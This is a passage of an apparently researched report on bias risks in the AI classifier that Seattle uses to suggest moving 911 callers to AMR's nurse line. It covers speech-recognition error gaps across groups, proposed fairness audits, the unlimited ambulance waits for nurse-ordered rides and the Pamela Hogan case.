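Evaluators can test for this sort of bias by changing only one detail of a call. They could take 500 transcripts from callers who needed an ambulance, change "I'm in my apartment" to "I'm in my tent", and run the classifier again. Housing is a good place to start because callers have to say where they are. Race and income are harder to test because callers seldom mention them, so evaluators would have to vary names, neighborhoods or dialect instead.

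Some changes in the score could be medically justified rather than biased. Living outdoors can make an infection or a cold night more dangerous, so a lower nurse-line score for the caller in the tent might be appropriate, but a higher one would be hard to defend. Clinicians should decide which changes are justified before anyone sees the results. The test is cheap and puts no patient at risk, and Corti could probably run it in a day.

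### The early audits

The officer who wrote the memo could draw on Tatman's 2017 study, which documented gender and dialect gaps in the accuracy of YouTube's automatic captions. The best-known study, published in PNAS the year after the warning, found that five commercial speech recognition systems had an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers (Koenecke et al., 2020). Scott and colleagues also cite these figures. The gap was just as large when people from both groups said identical phrases, which suggests that it came more from pronunciation than from vocabulary or grammar.

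Those averages understate the gap between Black and white speakers in the worst transcripts. The researchers also counted how many of thousands of short samples, about 15 seconds long on average, had at least half their words transcribed wrong. According to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, this happened in more than 20% of samples from Black speakers and fewer than 2% of those from white speakers. That is more than a tenfold difference, while the average error rates differed by a factor of less than two. The short-sample comparison is probably more relevant to Seattle, because the software reportedly uses only the first 30 seconds of a call.

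The closest thing to a local audit is a study by Scott and colleagues at the University of Washington. They tested the 2022 versions of speech systems from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM on 16 people from the Pacific Northwest. The average error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for Yakama speakers (members of a Native nation in central Washington) and 23% for ChicanX, or Mexican American, speakers. All 16 were native English speakers.

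Error rates differed greatly between suppliers. Amazon's system had error rates of 7% for white speakers and 13% for ChicanX speakers, while IBM's had 21% and 35%. With only four people in each group, one unusual voice could change these figures substantially. The participants also read single words in a fixed sentence under good recording conditions, unlike people calling 911.

The same problem has appeared in health care. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) compared machine transcripts of Black and white patients talking with nurses at home. Amazon's general transcription service had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to the review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*.

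### How far the gaps have closed

Ginjala and colleagues tested nine openly available models from three generations of design on about 43,000 recordings. To compare races, they used recordings of Americans who had all read the same prompts, and to compare accents, they used recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud. The table shows word error rates (in percent) for six of the models. The first two columns come from one set of recordings and the last two from another, so comparisons between the two pairs mean little.

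| Model | White | Black | US accent | Indian accent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wav2Vec2-large (oldest design) | 26.3 | 41.6 | 16.4 | 25.2 |
| Whisper-small | 10.5 | 18.6 | 11.5 | 17.6 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 9.4 | 10.2 | 7.5 | 19.0 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 7.6 | 12.1 | 10.6 | 12.9 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 4.9 | 11.7 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8 | 8.5 | 5.8 | 7.8 |

Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group in all nine models. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, made fewer mistakes with Black speakers than any other model did, but still three times as many as with white speakers. In the 2020 study the ratio was less than two. The absolute gap is now under 6 percentage points, compared with 16 then. The comparison is inexact because the 2020 study used interviews, which are harder to transcribe than read prompts. Still, it can be defended both that the gap has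 narrowed in percentage points and that it has grown as a ratio. The absolute gap matters more for a 911 caller because it measures how many more words the system gets wrong.

OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 had almost equal error rates for Black and white speakers, and the difference could be due to chance. But it was the worst of the nine for relative fairness across accents. It did worse with Indian-accented speech than a much smaller version of the same model, mainly because it added words that nobody had said. These insertions made up about half of its mistakes with these speakers, and many were a phrase repeated over and over. An upgrade that improves average accuracy can therefore make results worse for one group.

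In the prompted recordings, native Mandarin speakers speaking English had slightly lower error rates than native English speakers with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, and less than half the error rate with Whisper-large-v3. Ginjala and colleagues attribute this to the sample's makeup, in which the native English speakers were disproportionately Black or Native American. People who volunteer to read English prompts also presumably read English well, so the result is weak evidence of how the systems would perform for a frightened caller who knows only a few dozen English words.

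Gender gaps vary by system and by recording. Tatman found in 2017 that captions were worse for women. In Ginjala and colleagues' prompted recordings, every model had a higher error rate for men, and the most accurate model's rate was about twice as high (6.8% against 3.1%), but their other set of recordings showed almost no gap. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) also reports higher error rates for men in every analysis, though many of the differences were not statistically significant. The officer was right to name gender as a risk, but nobody could have told her which gender a given product would serve worse.

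All nine models also had their lowest error rates for speakers who described themselves as affluent, but their highest rates were usually for middle-income speakers.

Those results are for clean recordings. Ginjala and colleagues also tested recordings with added noise, echoes or silence, and with pieces of the sound cut out. Severe damage mostly narrowed the gaps because the software did poorly with everyone, but milder damage sometimes widened them. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B was the fairest model across accents on clean recordings, but moderate background noise raised its error rate from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents and lowered it from 4.6% to 3.9% for Canadian ones. A model that is fair on clean recordings may therefore not be fair on calls from a busy street.

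### Older callers and people with speech disabilities

Older people deserve particular attention because they need ambulances more often. *Back to Basics* (2026) explains that age can make a voice quieter, breathier and less steady. The usual training and test recordings come mostly from working-age adults. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026), a test with ten hours of older adults' speech in English and ten in Chinese, still found a performance gap for older speakers.

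The gap can be fairly small with good software. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) reports an 8.6% error rate for Whisper-large-v3 on older people's spontaneous speech. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (2025) reports 12% for the same model on older Dutch adults talking with a chatbot, compared with 4% on Dutch adults reading aloud, and attributes much of the difference to conversation being harder to transcribe than reading. In the English recordings, though, many errors were omissions, and the software was especially likely to leave out hesitations. Hesitation in an older caller can be a sign of confusion or breathlessness, which a dispatcher would want to know about.

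Results are worse for people whose illness affects their speech. Aphasia is a loss of language that often follows a stroke. In a 2025 test by Kollapally and Akers, cited in *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026), the best of four systems got about 21% of words wrong for the median speaker with aphasia. All four also produced too few verbs. Verbs are often crucial in an emergency, since "my husband, stairs" is unclear without "fell".

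*Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) lists worse results for people with Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome and dysarthria, which is slurred or weak speech caused by trouble controlling the muscles. It also cites a study in which error rates ranged from 15% to 34% for healthy older adults, depending on the task, and from 23% to 34% for those with memory complaints, mild impairment or dementia. The ranges overlap, so a test could find a large gap on an easy task and none on a hard one.

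Slurred speech and trouble finding words are also symptoms of a new stroke. A speech recognizer that fails on them would be failing partly because the caller is seriously ill, and the classifier would lose evidence when it matters most. This could happen to any caller, including those without a long-standing disability.

### Telephone and emergency audio

Telephone lines carry a narrower range of sound than a studio microphone, and people in an emergency don't speak as they would for a recording. Results on phone audio vary widely. In *Using automated syllable counting to detect missing information in speech transcripts*, human transcripts of telephone samples averaged 337 words and machine transcripts 180, so the software missed nearly half of what people said. Its error rate was 63%, compared with 24% for better recordings from an app. Yu, Vergez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the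 Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems in Home Healthcare Settings*, found an error rate of 19% on phone calls with patients, lower than the 26% for nurses' in-person visits.

Yu and colleagues may have found an explanation in the length of utterances. The error rate was 39% for utterances of four to eight words and fell as utterances got longer, and short ones were more common in the visits. They didn't analyze utterances of fewer than four words, but a dispatcher's script produces many of these. Callers would naturally answer "Is she breathing normally?" with one word or a sound like "mm-hm." According to the review *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, systems from Google and Amazon got such sounds, including "uh-uh," wrong more than 90% of the time. If Seattle's software stops after 30 seconds, it will miss most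 of the scripted answers, so this weakness may matter less there than in a system that processes the whole call.

*Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* (2025) is the study closest to a 911 call. It tested 12 speech models on 480 recordings modeled on conversations between bystanders and emergency medical technicians. The error rate for the whole conversation did not always match the error rate for symptoms, and the difference varied by model and microphone. A department that chose software by overall accuracy could get a system that handles greetings and street noise well but symptoms poorly.

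### How callers fare with human dispatchers

Any unfairness in the software should be compared with what happens without it. King County, which includes Seattle, is one of the most studied places in the world on this question. *The Need for More Prehospital Research on Language Barriers* (Tate, 2015) reviewed 22 publications on language barriers in emergency medical services, and eight of them came from research in the county.

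Bradley and colleagues (2011) studied 971 calls about cardiac arrests there. When callers had limited English, dispatchers took a median of 84 seconds to recognize the arrest, compared with 50 seconds for other callers. The odds that a bystander gave CPR were also about half as high for calls from people with limited English. Fewer of these patients survived, but the difference in survival could have been due to chance.

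Meischke and colleagues found similar problems in less extreme emergencies. In their 2010 study, 78% of the county's dispatchers who responded said that language barriers at least sometimes affected medical care. For life-threatening complaints, dispatchers sent basic and advanced crews together on 20% of calls from people with limited English and 38% of calls from others, although the complaints were similar. In 2013 they compared 272 calls with a language barrier to 272 without one. Dispatchers took longer to send help when there was a language barrier, and crews on the scene were more than twice as likely to need a change in the units assigned.

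Many of those changes were downgrades, in which an advanced crew turned out to be unnecessary. So dispatchers who couldn't understand a caller often seem to have sent more help as a precaution. That is sensible, and a nurse-line prompt discourages it.

Connecting to an interpreter took an average of 158 seconds in the 2013 study. Software that works from the first 30 seconds of a call would have finished by then, so an interpreter would be little help. Any score it produced for callers who need one would be based on whatever they managed to say in English, or on speech in a language the software may not handle.

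A Swedish study of 100 calls by Lindström and colleagues (2014) did not identify language as a barrier to accurate assessment by human dispatchers, even though about a third of the callers were not native speakers. The King County studies are more than a decade old, but they make it hard to argue that Seattle had a fair system before Corti's AI arrived.

### Could AI narrow the gaps?

Bill Schrier, who once led Seattle's information technology department, told Beekman that AI would spread in emergency triage "because it's going to improve the service". There is a good case that it would help most the callers who now get the worst service. Software applies the same weights to every call, while dispatchers differ from one another and from hour to hour, and can't all be retrained overnight. If the software fails with Vietnamese accents, evaluators can find the failure, and developers can collect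 more recordings and send the fix to every dispatcher's screen at once. Software could also recognize within seconds that a caller is speaking Somali and suggest an interpreter, saving time that dispatchers now lose.

Some evidence suggests that a better tool can help callers with limited English most, although the tool studied was not AI. In December 2014 the Los Angeles Fire Department replaced its dispatch script with a simpler one. In *Comparison of Emergency Medical Dispatch Systems for Performance of Telecommunicator-Assisted Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, Sanko, Feng and colleagues (2021) compared three months of cardiac arrest calls under each script. Dispatchers got chest compressions started by phone on 7 of 26 calls (27%) from people with limited English under the old script, and on 22 of 35 (63%) under the new one. (The paper's text gives these percentages as 28% and 69%.) For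 callers who spoke English well, the figure rose from 50% to 60%.

The same dispatchers did this with little retraining, and they didn't use interpreters significantly more often. Sanko and colleagues think the improvement came from asking fewer questions and from treating vague answers about breathing or consciousness as a sign of danger. The numbers are small, a before-and-after comparison can mislead, and survival didn't change. Callers with limited English still waited longer for the dispatcher to recognize the arrest. Even so, Seattle could copy the rule about vague answers directly. When the recognizer is unsure what a caller said, the software should show no prompt.

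Emily Bender argues that nobody can be sure a speech system works for callers whose speech it hasn't been tested on. Bender and Muldowney add that people calling 911 could not meaningfully consent even if the city told them about the AI. On this view, the city must show that the software works before using it on emergencies, even if critics can't point to a victim.

This seems right, and the optimistic case doesn't contradict it, because every advantage in that case depends on somebody testing the software by group and fixing what they find. Without those steps, applying the same rules to every call only means repeating the same mistake on every shift. Dispatchers' own gaps aren't an argument for using an untested system either, since the software's gaps may add to them.

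Bender and Muldowney go too far in two places. They write that one "can be sure" such a system will disproportionately affect people whose speech is outside the mainstream. That is likely for any given product, but the results for Whisper-large-v3 and for Mandarin speakers show that a particular gap can be small or even reversed. Ideally, they would also like the city to end its contract with Corti. Their argument supports turning off the prompts until someone has tested them, but it does not by itself count against Corti's call-taking script, which doesn't depend on understanding the caller's voice.

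### How an average hides the gap

The numbers in this example are invented. Among callers who need an ambulance, 2% of group A and 4% of group B get a wrong prompt, and dispatchers accept half of those prompts.

| Per 1,000 callers who need an ambulance | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong prompts | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong diversions | 10 | 20 |

If group B makes up a tenth of these callers, the overall rate of wrong prompts is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 4%, or 2.2%, which doesn't show that group B faces twice the risk of other callers. Removing group B's extra errors would lower the overall rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

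The example also assumes that dispatchers are equally good at rejecting wrong prompts for both groups, which may not be true. If they accepted a quarter of group A's wrong prompts but three quarters of group B's, because they had more trouble understanding group B, there would be 5 wrong diversions per 1,000 in group A and 30 in group B. The harm to group B would be six times as high, even though the software's error rate was only twice as high. Testing the software without the dispatchers would miss most of this difference.

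### The test Seattle would need

Neither the city nor Corti appears to have published an audit of how well Seattle's system works for different groups of callers. Scott and colleagues tested four commercial systems and Ginjala and colleagues tested nine open models, but none of them was Corti's. The results also differ so much between products that they aren't a safe basis for guessing how Corti's would perform.

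Evaluators should group callers at least by race, gender, accent and disability, the categories in the 2019 warning. It would make sense to add people aged 65 and over, people with limited English and people without housing. Evaluators should also separate patients who call for themselves from people who call about somebody else.

The number of calls needed to detect a difference depends on how rare the errors are. The figures below use a standard formula, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

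| Comparison | Assumed rates | Callers in each group |
|---|---|---:|
| Wrong prompts | 2% and 4% | about 1,140 |
| Wrong diversions | 1% and 2% | about 2,320 |
| Wrong diversions, smaller gap | 1% and 1.5% | about 7,750 |

The calls used in the evaluation should come from people who needed an ambulance, and mostly from different people, since a hundred calls from one man only show how well a system handles his voice. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) found that some subgroups in a widely used set of recordings had too few speakers to support a conclusion.

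Finding 1,140 calls from a group that makes up a tenth of callers would mean reviewing about 11,400 calls, roughly a month's worth in Seattle. If reviewers spent two minutes on each call to note accent and speech impairment, they would need 380 hours. This becomes impractical for rarer groups, so evaluators would do better to record scripted emergencies with volunteers who have the relevant accents or disabilities, then run the recordings through the software over a phone line.

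Evaluators would also have to know who needed an ambulance. The Seattle Fire Department already has an automated system that links crews' medical records with dispatch data, so this should be fairly easy to determine for callers who got a crew. The linked records would show how often the software prompted a transfer that the dispatcher rightly refused. For callers whom dispatchers did transfer, evaluators would need records from AMR and hospitals.

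Word error rate should be a minor measure in such a test. Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026) argue in *Beyond Word Error Rate* that it obscures failures affecting atypical speakers because it counts words without regard to meaning. Losing "not" from "he's not breathing" counts the same as losing "um". The main measures should be wrong prompts and wrong diversions per 1,000 callers who needed an ambulance, along with the share of wrong prompts that dispatchers accepted. Counting errors in symptoms and negations would help explain any gap between groups. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting each group's error rate as well as the ratio between groups, because the ratio can look fair when the software works badly for everyone.

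The department should decide before the test how large a gap would make it turn the prompts off. It should also repeat the test whenever Corti changes the model, because an upgrade can increase errors for some callers. Whisper-large-v3, for example, has a lower overall error rate than Whisper-medium, but its error rate for speakers with Indian accents is 19%, up from 13%.

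## What happens to callers sent to the nurse line

The harm from a wrong prompt depends on whether the nurses can get an ambulance within minutes to any caller who needs one. If they can, a mistaken transfer does little more than put the patient through a second conversation. The nurses send ambulances to most of their callers, but since 2022 the city has set no limit on how long those ambulances may take, and it doesn't record how long they take.

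### What the nurses can offer

The nurses work for AMR's parent company, Global Medical Response, at a call center outside Dallas. They can offer advice, virtual appointments and rides to clinics, or send callers to an emergency room by ambulance or ride-share. In 2024 they sent 59% of the Seattle callers they triaged to emergency rooms by ambulance and 14% by ride-share, according to AMR figures reported by Beekman in *10-hour ambulance delay puts Seattle’s 911 call triage under scrutiny*. The other 27% or so avoided the hospital.

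If the callers whom prompts add to the nurse line are like the rest, about 27 of every 100 avoid a hospital visit, as the city wanted. Another 59 still get an ambulance, but after a second conversation and under looser rules. Michael Sayre, the Fire Department's medical director, told Beekman he had hoped for more diversions and that the difficulty was finding other places that could see the patients. Money could also influence the nurses' decisions, since AMR can bill patients for ambulance rides but pays for the ride-share cars itself. There is no evidence that it does, but the city would have to review the decisions to rule it out.

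AMR says the nurses order ride-share cars only for patients who agree. Firehouse reported that the most common complaints among these riders in 2024 included abdominal pain, leg pain and anxiety. Abdominal pain is often harmless, but it can be a symptom of appendicitis. AMR gives the driver no special information about the passenger. Gena Shapiro, who uses a walker, accepted an Uber after calling 911 with severe knee pain. The nurse told her to be outside in five minutes, and the driver left her at the hospital's front entrance instead of the emergency room. The 2019 warning was about software, but disabled callers can also get worse service at this later stage.

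A nurse who thinks a caller needs immediate help can send the call back to Seattle's dispatchers. City and AMR representatives call this an important safeguard. AMR says it rarely happens, which could mean that dispatchers transfer the right people or that the nurses miss emergencies.

### The 2022 contract change

Before 2022, AMR's ambulances were supposed to arrive within 11½ minutes on more urgent calls and within an hour on less urgent ones, at least 90% of the time. They were late about 20% of the time in 2021, according to KUOW's *Seattle ambulance contractor paid nearly $1.4 million in fines last year*. Many were only minutes late, but a few took an hour or more to arrive. The company blamed staff shortages and crowded emergency rooms, where crews could wait up to four hours for a bed.

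AMR then agreed to triage Seattle's callers almost for free. When the nurse line opened in February 2022, the department changed AMR's contract to exempt nurse-ordered ambulances from all time standards. AMR leaves these rides out of its monthly reports to the department. There were more than 4,600 such rides in 2025, about 9% of the company's roughly 50,000 ambulance responses a year in the city.

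City and AMR officials argue that the exemption lets ambulances reach critical patients first. That is a good reason to let stable patients wait longer, perhaps several hours, but it doesn't justify having no limit or explain why the city stopped recording those waits. AMR also says it no longer incurs late penalties on the calls that still have standards, and credits the nurse line and better recruiting. This may be right, but AMR could get the same result by making exempt patients wait longer. Without records of those waits, the city can't tell how much of the improvement came from delaying those patients.

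Some senior officials did not know about the change. Lisa Herbold, who chaired the City Council's public safety committee in 2022, had supported the nurse line but told Beekman she would have objected if she had known the city would stop tracking these waits (*Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight*). Tim Burgess, a deputy mayor from 2022 to 2025, also did not know and called the change a mistake. The department says long-term "blanket" contracts like AMR's don't normally need council approval. So the council did not vote on the software that suggests a transfer or on the ambulance terms that apply after a transfer. The city signed a new five-year contract with AMR in September 2025 and kept the exemption.

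### Pamela Hogan's ten-hour wait

On April 8, 2022, two months after the nurse line opened, Pamela Hogan called 911 from her Seattle apartment at 4:18 p.m. She was 71 and had rheumatoid arthritis. Her knees hurt so much that she had been stuck in bed all day, and she asked to go to the emergency room. The dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line. A nurse ordered an ambulance and recommended care within four hours, and an AMR dispatcher estimated three to four hours. Hogan had already left the call and didn't hear either figure.

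She called 911 four more times:

- **4:26 p.m.** She explained that she couldn't walk to the door to let the crew in.
- **4:55 p.m.** She learned that the wait would be three to four hours. The Fire Department dispatcher suggested a cab, but she could not have gotten into one.
- **5:25 p.m.** She said she had congestive heart failure and asked, "Does that bump it up at all?" The dispatcher replied, "We're not going to play that game", and told her that calling repeatedly was not appropriate.
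- **8:28 p.m.** An AMR dispatcher told her to expect another 60 to 90 minutes.

At 2:29 a.m. an AMR dispatcher left a voicemail saying an ambulance was on its way. Hogan didn't answer her phone, and AMR canceled the ride three minutes after the crew reached her address, listing the reason as "patient not found." Six weeks later, someone found her body on her bedroom floor.

It isn't clear that the wait killed her. The medical examiner attributed her death to probable heart disease and dated it April 9, but phone records show calls from her phone to bank customer service numbers and a medical clinic on April 10. Her estate sued AMR and the city for gross negligence, and both denied the wrongful death allegations. AMR settled in the summer of 2026 under a confidential agreement, according to EMS1's *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman's 10-hour ambulance wait* (2026).

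The worst failure probably came after the nurse's decision. Not asking about Hogan's medical history was a serious omission, but the nurse did order an ambulance and set a reasonable-sounding deadline. Hogan's last call came just after that deadline passed, and the voicemail came six hours later. While she waited, she had no way to reach the nurse line directly with new information, and the 911 dispatchers she reached told her they could do nothing to speed up AMR.

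The contract change isn't solely to blame either, because AMR was often late in 2021, when every late ambulance counted against it. But under the old rules, Hogan's ambulance would have counted as late after an hour. About three dozen Seattle patients who called after her and did not go through the nurse line got AMR ambulances before hers was on its way. Some of them were presumably sicker than she seemed to be.

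Hogan's case shows that a wait this long was possible and that the contract allowed it, as it still does. Her wait may have been the longest in four years or one of dozens, and the city has no records that would show which.

### Why the AI did not cause Hogan's wait

Live prompts began in December 2023, 20 months after Hogan's calls, so the dispatcher who transferred her did it without one.

Some accounts have nevertheless connected the two. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a website that collects reports of harm from AI. An AI-generated summary on its page *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* lists "at least one wrongful death lawsuit" among the system's consequences. This is almost certainly Hogan's lawsuit, but the same summary dates the AI to December 2023, which contradicts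 the claim. The confusion is understandable because Beekman's June 2026 story about the AI also discussed the long waits on the nurse line. The OECD page carries a notice that its contents should not be treated as the organization's official view.

The summary also attributes delayed emergency responses to the AI. That could have happened since December 2023, because a prompt can move a caller from an ambulance with a time standard to one without. But nobody has publicly identified a caller whose response was delayed this way. The OECD's website lists Seattle's system as an incident, which it defines as a case where AI has led to harm. On the present evidence, the system is a hazard, the OECD's term for a case where AI could plausibly lead to harm.

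Hogan began her first call by describing her knees and did not mention her heart until the fourth, more than an hour later. If the software works from the first 30 seconds of a call, as the city has reported, it would have only the arthritis to assess in a similar call today and might well suggest the same transfer.

### The randomized trial in Washington, DC

The best evidence that a 911 nurse line can work comes from a randomized trial in Washington, DC, where AMR launched its nurse program in 2018. The Lab @ DC, a research team in the city government, ran the trial and described it in *911 Nurse Triage Line substantially reduces unnecessary ambulance dispatches* (2022). Kevin Wilson and colleagues published the results in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024.

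Calls were eligible for the trial if the problem was on an approved list of complaints, such as indigestion, sunburn and flu-like symptoms, according to the McCourt School of Public Policy's *How nurse-led triage is better connecting DC’s 911 callers to appropriate care*. The call-taker's computer randomly assigned each eligible call to one of two groups. In one group, the call-taker could offer only the usual emergency response, while in the other they could also connect the caller with a nurse. The trial ran from April 2018 to March 2019 and included 6,053 calls.

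| Outcome | Usual response (3,023 calls) | Nurse available (3,030 calls) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ambulance dispatched | 97% | 56% |
| Patient taken to hospital by ambulance | 73% | 45% |
| Emergency department visit within 24 hours (Medicaid patients) | 29.5% | 25.1% |
| Primary care visit within 24 hours (Medicaid patients) | 2.5% | 8.2% |

The effect on ambulances is large, and differences between the callers are unlikely to explain it because the calls that could go to a nurse were chosen at random. The effects on later care are smaller, and the researchers could measure them only for the 51% of patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Six months after the call, the two groups no longer differed in their use of emergency departments or primary care.

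The trial provides much less information about safety. According to the Lab's 2022 account, the emergency department figure covers only treatment for non-emergency conditions, so it doesn't show whether any patients turned out to be seriously ill. The published summaries do not report deaths or missed emergencies. The trial was too small to measure rare harms. Even if none of the 3,030 callers in the nurse group had died because of a missed emergency, the true rate of such deaths could have been as high as about 1 in 1,000, by a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of people). Dispatchers transferred about 8,000 callers to Seattle's nurse line in 2025, so that rate would mean about eight deaths a year.

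Seattle's line also differs from the one in the trial. DC's nurses sat in the 911 center, and an approved list determined who was eligible. In Seattle, a classifier suggests some of the transfers, and the DC trial can't show whether it selects the right people.

DC also seems to have been better at finding alternatives to the emergency room. By 2024 its program had triaged nearly 75,000 calls and directed about 35,000 of the callers, or 47%, to other kinds of care, compared with a little over a quarter in Seattle. The two cities may transfer different kinds of callers, but DC also changed its Medicaid rules to pay for same-day rides to clinics, which made the alternatives easier to use.

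According to The Lab @ DC's *Can nurses at the 911 call center improve care?*, DC activists were concerned that nobody had told them about the changes to 911. The researchers invited them to the office before the launch and went through the plan. Seattle could have done the same before it turned on the live prompts.

### Studies of nurses' safety

Two other studies are mildly reassuring about the nurses. *Emergency Medical Services Telephone Referral Program* (Smith, Culley and Plorde, 2001) examined the transfer of nonurgent 911 calls to a consulting nurse and found fewer basic-level ambulance or aid-crew responses, high patient satisfaction and no adverse outcomes. *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* (2020) found that nurses on after-hours primary care phone lines were less likely than general practitioners to underestimate how urgent a problem was, and more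 likely to overestimate it.

AMR's nurses may be similarly cautious, since they send a high share of callers to hospital by ambulance. But that caution does little to help a patient whose ambulance leaves six hours after the nurse's deadline. AMR's nurses may also differ from those in the studies. Conrad Fivaz, medical director of a rival nurse-line company, told Beekman that AMR has used less-qualified nurses for some patients. He has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the city could check his claim by asking AMR for the nurses' qualifications.

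### Safeguards in other cities

Other places have made different choices, which Beekman compared in *Seattle patient’s 10-hour wait for ambulance raises concerns about 911 triage systems*.

| Place | Time standards for nurse-ordered ambulances? | Other arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle | No | City does not track waits |
| Spokane, Washington | No strict limits | Also uses AMR |
| Santa Clara County, California | No, under the contract its former medical director described | He was never satisfied with the transparency |
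| Vancouver, Washington | Yes | City tracks waits and can penalize AMR |
| Washington, DC | Yes | Nurse in the 911 center, checks of medical histories |
| Fort Worth, Texas | Yes, under its former administrator | Automatic upgrades after repeated calls or long delays |

Vancouver, Washington, is the most useful comparison for Seattle because it uses the same company, AMR. AMR accepts time standards and penalties for nurse-ordered ambulances there, so a nurse line doesn't require an exemption from them. But Vancouver is much smaller, and AMR might ask for more money to accept the same terms in Seattle.

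Fort Worth's automatic upgrades would have helped Hogan more directly than the other safeguards. Repeated calls or an unexpected delay could send a patient back to a nurse or bring a paramedic to check on them. Seattle's system has no such automatic triggers. They would also offer some protection against a bad prompt, because they depend on what happens after the transfer. They would work even if the software, the dispatcher and the nurse had all misjudged the first call.

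Some experts proposed the simpler rule that an ambulance should arrive within the time the nurse recommends. Amber Sabbatini, who researches health care systems at the University of Washington, supports it. The rule would still let stable patients wait, and the nurses already set the deadlines.

### The September 2026 hearing and the budget

Councilmember Bob Kettle, who chairs the public safety committee, supports the nurse line but said in March 2026 that he was "not happy" reading about Hogan's experience. He invited fire officials to a committee meeting that September and pointed out that the city couldn't know whether her wait was unusual. After the meeting, he told Beekman that the city should track waits for nurse-ordered ambulances and consider time standards for them.

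Fire Chief Harold Scoggins defended the nurse line by citing the shortage of units. He said stricter terms would need AMR's agreement because the company is in the first years of its new contract. The two sides could in theory change the contract before it expires, but the details could be complicated. The department had not yet raised the matter with AMR, though Scoggins said, "We can ask that question."

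Tracking nurse-ordered rides should be easier to arrange than time standards. AMR already keeps at least some of the necessary records, since a dispatch log from the Hogan lawsuit shows when the crew reached her address and when the ride was canceled. The city could ask for the same information on all nurse-ordered rides before agreeing on a time limit, and would need it to set the limit sensibly.

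Councilmember Rob Saka welcomed the dispatchers' control over transfers and said that humans must remain in the loop "end to end in the journey", KIRO 7 reported. The department does not meet that standard. A dispatcher can reject a prompt, but after a transfer the caller depends on AMR's nurses and dispatchers, possibly for hours, and nobody at the city is checking how long the ambulance takes.

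The council has since voted 7–2 to approve the city's 2027–2028 budget on November 20 (Chitnis, 2026, *Seattle City Council approves final 2027-2028 budget*). Mayor Katie Wilson had proposed less money for the Fire Department, which warned that the cuts could limit emergency response (KIRO 7, 2026, *Mayor Katie Wilson’s $9.1 billion budget proposes more police and less fire*). The council reversed the proposed firefighter cuts. But the vast majority of its added spending relies on money labeled as one-time, so the extra staffing may not be secure (Barnett, 2026, *Council Passes Budget Stuffed With Unsustainable New Spending, Rejects Fiscal Guardrails*).

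More firefighters would ease the shortage of units that Scoggins described, but they would help callers waiting for a nurse-ordered ambulance less, because AMR provides those rides. That could change if the city took over more ambulance work, an idea that Wilson and the firefighters' union both expressed interest in during March. Otherwise, a time limit for these ambulances would have to be set through AMR's contract, which is due to run until 2030.
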